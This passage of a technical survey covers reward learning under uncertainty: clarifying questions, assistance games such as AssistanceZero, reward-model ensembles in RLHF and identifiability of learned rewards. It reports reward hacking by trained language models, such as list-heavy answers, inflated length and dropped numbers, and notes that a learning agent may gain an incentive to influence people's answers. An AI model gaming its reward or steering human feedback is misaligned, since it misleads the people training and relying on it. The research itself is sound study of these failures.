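Here ρ is the expected reward while the agent waits, and T^q is the chance of being in state s′ when the answer arrives, discounted for the delay. The final term is the value of continuing from s′ with the new belief. Cohn and colleagues treat that value as a reward for being in s′ when the answer arrives, so ordinary planning can find the best waiting policy for each question. Their algorithm, JQTP, then picks the best pair of question and waiting policy, but it is still myopic.

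They tested it on an agent that builds a machine from three components, each with three possible types. The agent needs at least six steps, pays 0.2 for every step until it finishes, and can't change a component once it has chosen the type. It could ask one free question at the start and got the answer two steps later. Over 180 trials, the methods ranked as follows:

1. JQTP, which asked about the components it was least sure of and meanwhile assembled the others.
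2. Asking the best question for an agent that carries on with its original plan.
3. Asking nothing.
4. Asking the best question for an agent that stands still until the answer arrives.

JQTP was certain to come first, since it is optimal when the agent can ask only one question and must ask it at the start. The last-place result is more informative, because asking before doing anything else was worse here than not asking, even though the question was free.

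JQTP must plan for every belief that an answer could produce, so Cohn and colleagues also tried grouping similar beliefs. With 20 groups instead of 382 beliefs, the agent did nearly as well using about 30% of the computation. The reduction may be smaller in other problems, because only ten of the 382 beliefs were distinct.

### When the person acts to teach

The game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is now usually called an assistance game. Its shared reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions and only the person knows the parameter θ. The game builds on earlier work by Fern and colleagues that treated the person as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead let the person take the robot into account when choosing her actions. She has a reason to teach the robot because she gets more reward if it learns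 θ.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items first, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If the person considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then concludes that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under these assumptions, she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

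Even if the robot expects an expert demonstration, giving one may not be the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to break IRL's assumption about them.

Finding the best pair of policies is easier than in most games with hidden information, because only θ is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single POMDP can represent the whole game, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. But each action in this POMDP must specify what the person would do under every possible θ. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations for each robot action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by exploiting the person's full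 information. It also drops the assumption that she acts perfectly. In the larger games this method could solve, the person's actions taught the robot about θ, and the robot earned more reward for her by interpreting them as teaching.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games that take much less computation to solve. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place, one each. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. If the robot assumes she is ignoring it, it expects her to do this always for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. Its probability for the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts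 its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot also completes the tall shape, so she cannot get the wide shape with either move.

A robot that assumes she is teaching instead reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by placing her block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants the wide shape. Signaling the tall shape this way sacrifices no reward, because both moves are equally good for building it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has an unmistakable signal that sacrifices no reward, one round of such reasoning solves the game exactly. This takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

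However, the person has to use the same code. If she isn't trying to teach and wants the tall shape, she will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. With the same prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, this robot is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the robot that assumes she is ignoring it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot gives her more control, since she can get either shape by choosing the right move. Their results come from calculations, so it is still an open question whether people would discover that move. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees the reward after each round but not what its other actions would have earned.

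### Learning and acting together

An agent could also learn the reward function first and act on it afterwards. Shah, Freire and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that doing both together is better. One reason is that an agent planning the whole interaction can still choose to ask everything first, so its best plan is at least as good as the best plan with two separate phases.

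Waiting to ask is better when the agent can first find out whether the answer matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a van is blocking the way across the flower bed, and the robot can't see the van until it gets there. If the robot asks "A or B?" before setting off, the answer is useful only half the time, so the expected value of information (EVOI) is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. Asking reduces the reward by 1, which leaves a net gain of 0.25, so the robot would ask under the stopping rule. But if it waits until it can see the bed and asks only if the way is clear, its expected gain is 0.5 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.75.

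This argument compares the best possible plans, but the combined problem is harder to solve, and an agent that solves it badly can do worse than one that learns first. Acting while learning may also give the agent an incentive to influence the person's answers.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about 20 or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, using ten block types (including air), but only the person can see the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 when either does so incorrectly.

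Shah and colleagues had shown that if the person's policy is fixed, the assistant's problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant hardly helped, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves with the help of a neural network. The network in AssistanceZero also predicts the person's next action and the block type in each cell of the finished house. To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures:

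1. Pick an assistant action that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Sample the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals, given everything that has happened so far in the simulation.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, estimate its value with the network, and update the values of the actions that led there.

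Step 3 uses the mean reward, but under a belief that changes with the person's simulated actions. The search can therefore take into account what the assistant will learn later. In tests with a simulated person on 1,000 episodes with new houses, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
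| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well using its trained network without search, so its advantage over PPO comes from training rather than extra computation during the game.

The assistant also needs to train with a realistic model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that chose actions to maximise reward, including one close to the Boltzmann model, predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise was a model that used imitation to guide a search for rewarding actions. After 20 minutes it had completed 91% of a house, compared with 95% for real people. Assistants trained with the purely reward-maximising models performed worst.

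Sixteen people then tried the final assistant. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other blocks with the same mistake.

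The comparison with imitation isn't quite even. The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated episodes, but it had only about nine recorded sessions to learn how to help from. AssistanceZero could be trained to help in simulation for as many episodes as needed.

AssistanceZero also cannot ask questions. It can only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing, so it learns by watching the person and by having her correct its mistakes. Placing a block it is unsure about can serve as a question, but she has to use an action to answer "no". Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with messages as actions and a reward for completing the user's task by the end of the conversation. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but the team has not yet built one.

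## Applying the methods to learned reward models and language models

We can describe a chat assistant's job as an MDP. The state is the conversation so far, each action adds the next word or part of a word, and a trajectory is a complete response. Nobody can write down a reward function for such responses, so developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

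The methods for small MDPs require too much computation when the reward model is a neural network. Each reward candidate is a setting of millions or billions of weights, so the agent can't list the candidates or sum over them. To sample from the exact posterior, it would have to run the whole network on every comparison at each of many thousands of steps. To compute a question's EVOI, it would have to train a new policy for every possible answer. Researchers therefore keep either a handful of reward models or a full belief over a small part of one model, and use the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty.

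### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

The simplest substitute for a posterior is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different random starting weights or on different data. Ideally, their predictions agree where the data determine the reward and differ elsewhere. But each member is a best fit to its data, and nothing ensures that members appear in proportion to their posterior probability, so an ensemble is not a true sample from the posterior.

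Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an ensemble to choose questions. They built on Wilson and colleagues' trajectory comparisons, but learned a neural-network reward instead of a target policy and let the two clips start from different states. While the agent trained on the predicted reward, the method repeated these steps:

1. Collect pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour, ten times as many as people will compare.
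2. Have each of three reward predictors predict the person's choice for every pair.
3. Show people the pairs for which the predictions vary most.
4. Retrain each predictor on a random resample of all the answers so far.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

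The selection rule contributed little to the method's success. When Christiano and colleagues chose queries at random instead, performance improved in some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and left EVOI to future work. Asking for comparisons throughout training mattered more. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictors captured only part of the reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A random question about the agent's current behaviour is therefore already fairly informative.

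The way an agent measures disagreement also matters. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of predictors that favour the first clip. With three predictors, this score is 0 if they all favour the same clip and 2/9 otherwise, so it can't rank the pairs on which they differ. It also ignores how confident the predictions are. Suppose ten predictors each give a probability that the person will choose the first clip:

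| Predictions | p(1 − p) | Variance of the probabilities | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 0.51, five of 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Five of 0.9, five of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The first pair is almost a tie, so the agent would learn very little from the answer, yet both pairs get the highest possible score. Volume removal has the same weakness. The paper also tests information gain, which avoids this problem. It estimates information gain from an ensemble or from dropout, which produces varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it.

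The agent can also use disagreement to decide when not to ask a question. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), the agent scores disagreement among its predictions from 0 for consensus to 1 for an even split, and asks the person only about pairs that score above a threshold. This saves effort if the predictions are right when they agree, but they may all be wrong in the same way.

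### A full belief over the last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, kept a real posterior by restricting it to the last layer of the network. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learned to play Atari games from ranked demonstrations:

1. Train a network to summarise each game state s as 64 features, φ(s), using the rankings and side tasks such as predicting the next state.
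2. Freeze the network and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s).
3. Add up the features along each demonstration τ to get its total, Φ(τ).
4. Sample the weights w by MCMC.

The likelihood comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with w·Φ(τ) as the total reward of a demonstration. The feature totals stay fixed, so the sampler never has to plan or run the network again. With 66 comparisons, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would have required more than ten hours of training for a single sample.

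The samples also make it easy to check a policy. The agent estimates the policy's expected feature totals once, much as it would use an occupancy measure, and multiplies them by each sampled w. Brown and colleagues compared the mean of the resulting values with their 5th percentile:

| Game | Policy | Mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of four partly trained agents | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
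| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Worst of four partly trained agents | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator times out, so a reward function that gives a little for each step will overrate it. The 5th percentile of the agent's return under the posterior reveals this problem. In Breakout, however, the same test ranks doing nothing above the worst trained agent and rates by far the best policy as the riskiest. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the posterior still gave some probability to reward functions that penalize hitting the upper rows of bricks.

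Brown and colleagues corrected both mistakes by ranking one run of the best policy above all the demonstrations and one run of doing nothing below them. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the best policy and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing. A low percentile can therefore mean only that a policy is unfamiliar, and the agent has to ask to find out whether the policy is also bad.

Bayesian REX represents only uncertainty about w. If the 64 features leave out something the person cares about, every sampled reward function omits it too, and the posterior may still be narrow. The rankings in these games came from the true scores, not from people's judgments.

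### Penalising uncertain rewards

The other use for the spread is to make the agent cautious. During training, a language model finds responses that the reward model scores highly, and some of them score highly only because the reward model is wrong. Eventually the true quality falls while the predicted reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

The usual defence is to keep the trained policy π close to the starting policy π₀:

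$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. With an ensemble, the penalty can apply only to responses whose scores are uncertain.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose the robot in the yard has ten reward models. Seven of them match r₁, and r₂, r₃ and r₄ have one each. With λ = 0.5, the results are:

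| Plan | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (across the bed) | 5.8 | −4 | −14.8 |
| B (round, first spot) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |

The robot crosses the bed if it chooses by the mean, but goes around it under both cautious rules. The variance penalty changes the decision once λ exceeds about 0.14. But it penalizes possible values above the mean as well as those below it, so A's score falls partly because A might be worth 10.

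*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the reward model's single score with a distribution and deriving the penalty from one principle. One of its two routes is distributionally robust optimisation. Imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution towards low rewards but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from the original. The standard result is that the adversary can push the value down to

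$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). The expression approaches the mean as τ grows and the lowest possible reward as τ shrinks towards zero.

Coste and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a large reward model in place of people, following Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each, on comparisons from the large model, which had 7 billion. They then used the large model to judge the results. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

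The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels (70% in the abstract). The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were flipped.

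Under PPO, which trains the language model itself, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using comparisons labelled by people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models using different seeds. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks.

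The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when they chose the best of 16 responses, models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they gave each other's choices scores that were too high. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore misses part of the uncertainty.

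Combining the scores also requires care, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between responses to the same prompt. If one model gives every response 10 points more than the others do, it never supplies the lowest score, and the minimum ignores it. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. (They print the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sum away from zero.)

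They then compared ensembles of five on a task of summarising Reddit posts. With best-of-n sampling and the largest reward models, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summaries to those of the starting policy this often:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning, but they did not stop reward hacking. When an assistant was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human-labelled data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

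A simple equation shows why the ensemble missed them. Write the score from model i as

$$r_i=r^*+c+e_i,$$

where r\* is the true reward, c is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is the error particular to model i. Averaging reduces the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. The variance across models depends only on the individual errors, so penalising it does nothing about c either. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses. Training moves the policy far from that boundary, where all the models can extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

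This may also explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. They flipped labels at random, which adds noise but no consistent preference for, say, long answers. Human labels can contain such preferences, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same bias.

The amount of reward hacking detected also depends on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues used a main judge trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. They detected more reward hacking with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies ensembles through the covariance of their evaluators' scores, but does not claim that covariance fully describes what an optimiser can exploit.

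### Making the members cheaper

A large ensemble uses a lot of memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compare three designs for k reward models. M is the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in the final layer that produces the score, and A the number in an adapter:

| Design | Parameters |
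|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) |
| Shared network, separate final layers | M + kL |
| Shared network, separate final layers and adapters | M + kL + kA |

The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Each reward model can therefore adjust the shared network slightly without its own copy.

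In tests with a 7-billion-parameter language model and three reward models, ensembles consistently beat a single reward model. The adapter ensemble performed best under PPO, where three separate reward models did not fit in memory. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the PPO-trained policy averaged 4.35 ± 0.12 with adapters and 4.20 ± 0.10 with only separate final layers. That difference is small relative to the margins. The adapter ensemble also followed a different training schedule, which reserved the human-labelled comparisons for the second stage, so the adapters may not be the only cause of the difference.

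*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a reward model with three final layers reached a true reward similar to that of three separate models, and needed one pass through the data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews mixture-of-experts reward models, which send each input to a few specialised parts of a network, and notes that this design generally makes the reward model slower to run.

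All these savings come from sharing a pretrained network, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles are more robust when their members are pretrained separately. A designer who only adds final layers to a shared network may get a more accurate average without learning much more about where it is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean worked no better than using the mean alone. The mean also performed best or nearly best in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' comparisons. In these two studies, most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging out individual errors rather than from caution about uncertain rewards.

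### Choosing preference data for language models

If ensembles miss shared errors, they may also be poor at choosing which comparisons people should label. Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 with ensembles of language reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that choosing comparisons by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to fine-tuning all the models from the same language model.

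Many newer methods have no separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. The change in a response's probability then serves as its implied reward. *CoAct* (2026) describes three selection rules for this setting, all from earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues:

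- **Entropy.** Choose the prompts for which the language model's own output is most uncertain.
- **Preference certainty.** Choose the pairs for which the model is least sure which response the person will prefer.
- **Both.** Filter the prompts by entropy, generate pairs of responses for those that remain, and choose the least certain pairs.

Like volume removal, preference certainty can waste labels on pairs that the person would like equally. Entropy measures how varied the model's answers might be, but that variety may not matter to the person.

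*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested such a two-stage rule in online DPO, where the language model keeps generating new responses for comparison as it trains. The rule chose prompts by entropy, then filtered response pairs by the difference between their rewards. It offered "little to no benefit" over random choice, and this held when different judges, including GPT-5, supplied the labels. The paper attributes this to the variety of responses the current model generates and to how much the model already knows from pretraining. The first explanation fits Christiano and colleagues' experience, where random questions about current behaviour also did well.

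However, the null result covers only one selection rule, and the paper leaves models with 70 billion or more parameters for future work. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that part of the problem is the usual selection criteria, which were not designed for comparisons. Many methods borrow D-optimality, which minimises the overall volume of uncertainty about the reward parameters, or G-optimality, which minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Zhao and Jun propose two methods designed for comparisons and report that both needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data. For one of the methods, they also prove a bound on the number of labels needed, and this bound adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

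*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, aims its questions at finding the best policy. It starts with a fixed set of comparisons, then adds new ones with an algorithm called PSPL. For large problems, PSPL replaces the exact posterior with a Bayesian bootstrap:

1. Keep each old comparison with probability 0.6 and each new one with probability 0.75.
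2. Shift the prior by a random amount.
3. Fit the reward and the dynamics to what remains, and treat the result as one sample from the posterior.
4. Repeat to get a second sample, then plan and ask as in Novoseller and colleagues' dueling posterior sampling.

The response model includes how consistently the person chooses and how well she knows the true reward. In two small control problems, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods, one of them dueling posterior sampling. It also earned a higher final reward than dueling posterior sampling in an image-generation task. These tests do not show how many labels PSPL saved by selecting its questions, because neither earlier method chose questions at random and one started without the old comparisons.

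The paper's four authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, write that choosing questions in this way during training, known as online active learning from preferences, is infeasible in practice. Their reason is that developers typically collect comparisons in fixed batches and train a reward model on them before reinforcement learning begins. They therefore designed PSPL for cases where most of the data already exist and only a few more questions are possible. A developer could still choose each batch actively, but the answers would come too late to guide the other questions in it.

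### Clarifying questions

A deployed assistant can also ask its user what she wants. Such a question has a value that the assistant can calculate in the same way as for the robot in the yard. Suppose a user writes "tidy up my notes", and the assistant thinks she wants light edits with probability 0.6 and a summary in place of the notes with probability 0.4:

| Response | She wants light edits | She wants a summary | Average |
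|---|---|---|---|
| Light edits | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Summary | −10 | 10 | −2.0 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should make light edits. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it earns a reward of 10 whichever edit she wants, so the question has an EVOI of 2.4. If interrupting her reduces the reward by 1, it should ask. If light edits are instead worth 9 to someone who wanted a summary, the EVOI falls to 0.4, and the assistant should make them without asking. Its uncertainty about her request is 0.97 bits in both cases, so an assistant that asks whenever it is unsure would interrupt her unnecessarily in the second case.

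To build such a table, a language model could generate several interpretations of the request, draft a response for each, and have a reward model score every draft under every interpretation. This avoids training a new policy for each answer. But if none of the interpretations matches what she meant, the assistant may calculate that asking a question has no value and confidently do the wrong thing. Any errors in the reward model also affect the estimate.

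Training can also discourage an assistant from asking questions. A reward model that scores only the next message may give a question a low score, because its benefit comes later in the conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose rewarding the assistant for completing the task by the end of the conversation, which would remove this disadvantage.

The assistant could instead show the user two finished drafts and let her choose. Cohn, Singh and Durfee's result implies that asking her to choose between the best pair of drafts is at least as useful as any other question with two answers, but only if all questions take equal effort to answer. Reading two long drafts takes much more time than answering "Light edits or a summary?", so the short question will often be better.

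## Checking whether the data can identify the reward

More data usually narrows the agent's belief, but it can't separate reward functions that predict the same data. If each possible observation has the same probability under both of two candidates, their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at its prior value. A designer therefore needs to know which reward functions she can't distinguish with her data, and whether the agent would act differently under them.

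### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The extreme case is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and so always belongs to the set of matching reward functions that Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of optimal demonstrations can rule it out. Demonstrations from a noisily rational person, however, rule it out if she clearly favours some actions, because she would choose at random under a constant reward.

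Other ambiguities are harder to spot. Suppose a person in a corridor can press one of two buttons, once. Button a opens the door to a room she likes, and button b does nothing. She always presses a. Once inside, she stays, and she gets a reward of 1 for every step she begins in the room. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so pressing a is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Two other reward functions explain her choice equally well, but they do not all agree if someone swaps the wires so that b opens the door:

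| Reward function | Value of a | Value of b | Value of a, rewired | Value of b, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step in the room | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 for entering the room | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 for pressing a | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The reward for entering the room is a version of the reward for being there, produced by potential shaping. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

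$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state. Here the room has potential 10 and the corridor 0. Entering the room then pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and staying there pays 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

Along any trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every trajectory from the same start state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so shaping remains harmless after the rewiring. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or a positive linear transformation may make the agent choose a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

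The reward for pressing a is not a shaped version of the other two, but it differs from the reward for entering the room only on events that can't happen under the present wiring, such as b opening the door.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward are undetectable from each kind of data, even in unlimited amounts. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. One of the changes they study, S′-redistribution, moves reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. It also allows any change to the rewards of impossible transitions, as in the button example.

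| Data | Changes the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational actions in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of short runs from any state | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all start states, and changes to unreachable transitions |
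| Error-free comparisons of short runs | Changes to impossible transitions, positive rescaling and, in some MDPs, any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zeros at zero |

Noisy data can reveal more than perfect data because the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly the person prefers one run to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, she picks a run whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 about 88% of the time. If she never makes mistakes, she picks the better run every time in both cases, and the agent learns only how the runs rank. The ranking may not be enough for planning. For example, if one policy always leads to a middling result and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability, the ranking of the three results doesn't show which policy is better.

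As Skalse and colleagues stress, this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. It also requires seeing every pair many times and knowing β. If β is unknown, the answers determine only β times the reward, so the agent knows which policy is best but not whether the gain justifies asking another question.

Comparisons can also help the robot tell apart rewards that lead to the same actions. Suppose button a opens the door only 90% of the time. A reward of 9 for entering the room makes pressing the button worth 8.1, and so does a reward of 8.1 for the press itself. The robot can't tell these rewards apart by watching her press the button. But it can show her two clips of someone pressing it, one where the door opens and one where it jams. If she cares about the room, she will prefer the first. If the door never jams, there is no real clip of a jam to show her. The robot could show her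 an animation of one, but Skalse and colleagues' theorems cover only runs that can happen.

The result for short runs also assumes that the runs can have different lengths. If they are all equally long, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals in a comparison by the same amount, so the answers can't be used to detect the constant. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the agent can end the task, a large enough positive constant gives it a reason to keep going.

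### When the ambiguity matters

According to decision theory, the agent can ignore any ambiguity that doesn't affect its choice of policy. Suppose the robot will press a button on the person's behalf, and it considers "9 for entering the room" and "9 for pressing a" equally likely. With the current wiring, it should press a in either case, so asking which reward is correct would have an EVOI of zero.

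Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. A kind of data is good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that predict the same data also give the same result for that purpose. With a finite list of candidates, a designer can apply the test directly:

1. Group the candidates that predict the same data.
2. For each candidate, find the best policies in every environment where the agent will work.
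3. Look for groups whose members disagree about those policies.

If the agent will plan only in the environment where it learned, most of the data in the table pass this check, but error-free comparisons can fail it when the results of actions are uncertain.

The test's result changes once the dynamics change. After the rewiring, each button is worth 4.5 to the robot on average, and knowing the true reward function would raise this to 9, so the EVOI is now 4.5. If the robot has to ask before any rewiring, and it thinks there is a 10% chance of rewiring, the question is worth 0.45. A robot that assumes the wiring will never change puts the value at zero and doesn't ask.

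The damage can be much greater than one wrong button. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data cannot distinguish reward functions that differ by S′-redistribution, then we can pick any average rewards for the agent's actions wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, and some reward function that fits the data will produce them. So if a robot is trained in a simulator that gets every transition slightly wrong, its demonstrations guarantee nothing about the average rewards of its actions outside the simulator. In practice, the prior or the learning algorithm determines which of the reward functions that fit the data is chosen.

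This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. A designer can rule out S′-redistribution by assuming that reward depends only on the current state and action. She can also rule out "9 for pressing a" by assuming that reward depends only on the current state. But if the person actually enjoys pressing the button, this second assumption also rules out the true reward function.

### A second environment or discount factor

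Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask how much a change of circumstances would reveal. Their expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of her action choices. She therefore tries every action sometimes, and picks better ones exponentially more often. The reward f depends only on the state and action. For any policy π of this kind and any numbers v(s), exactly one reward function makes π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

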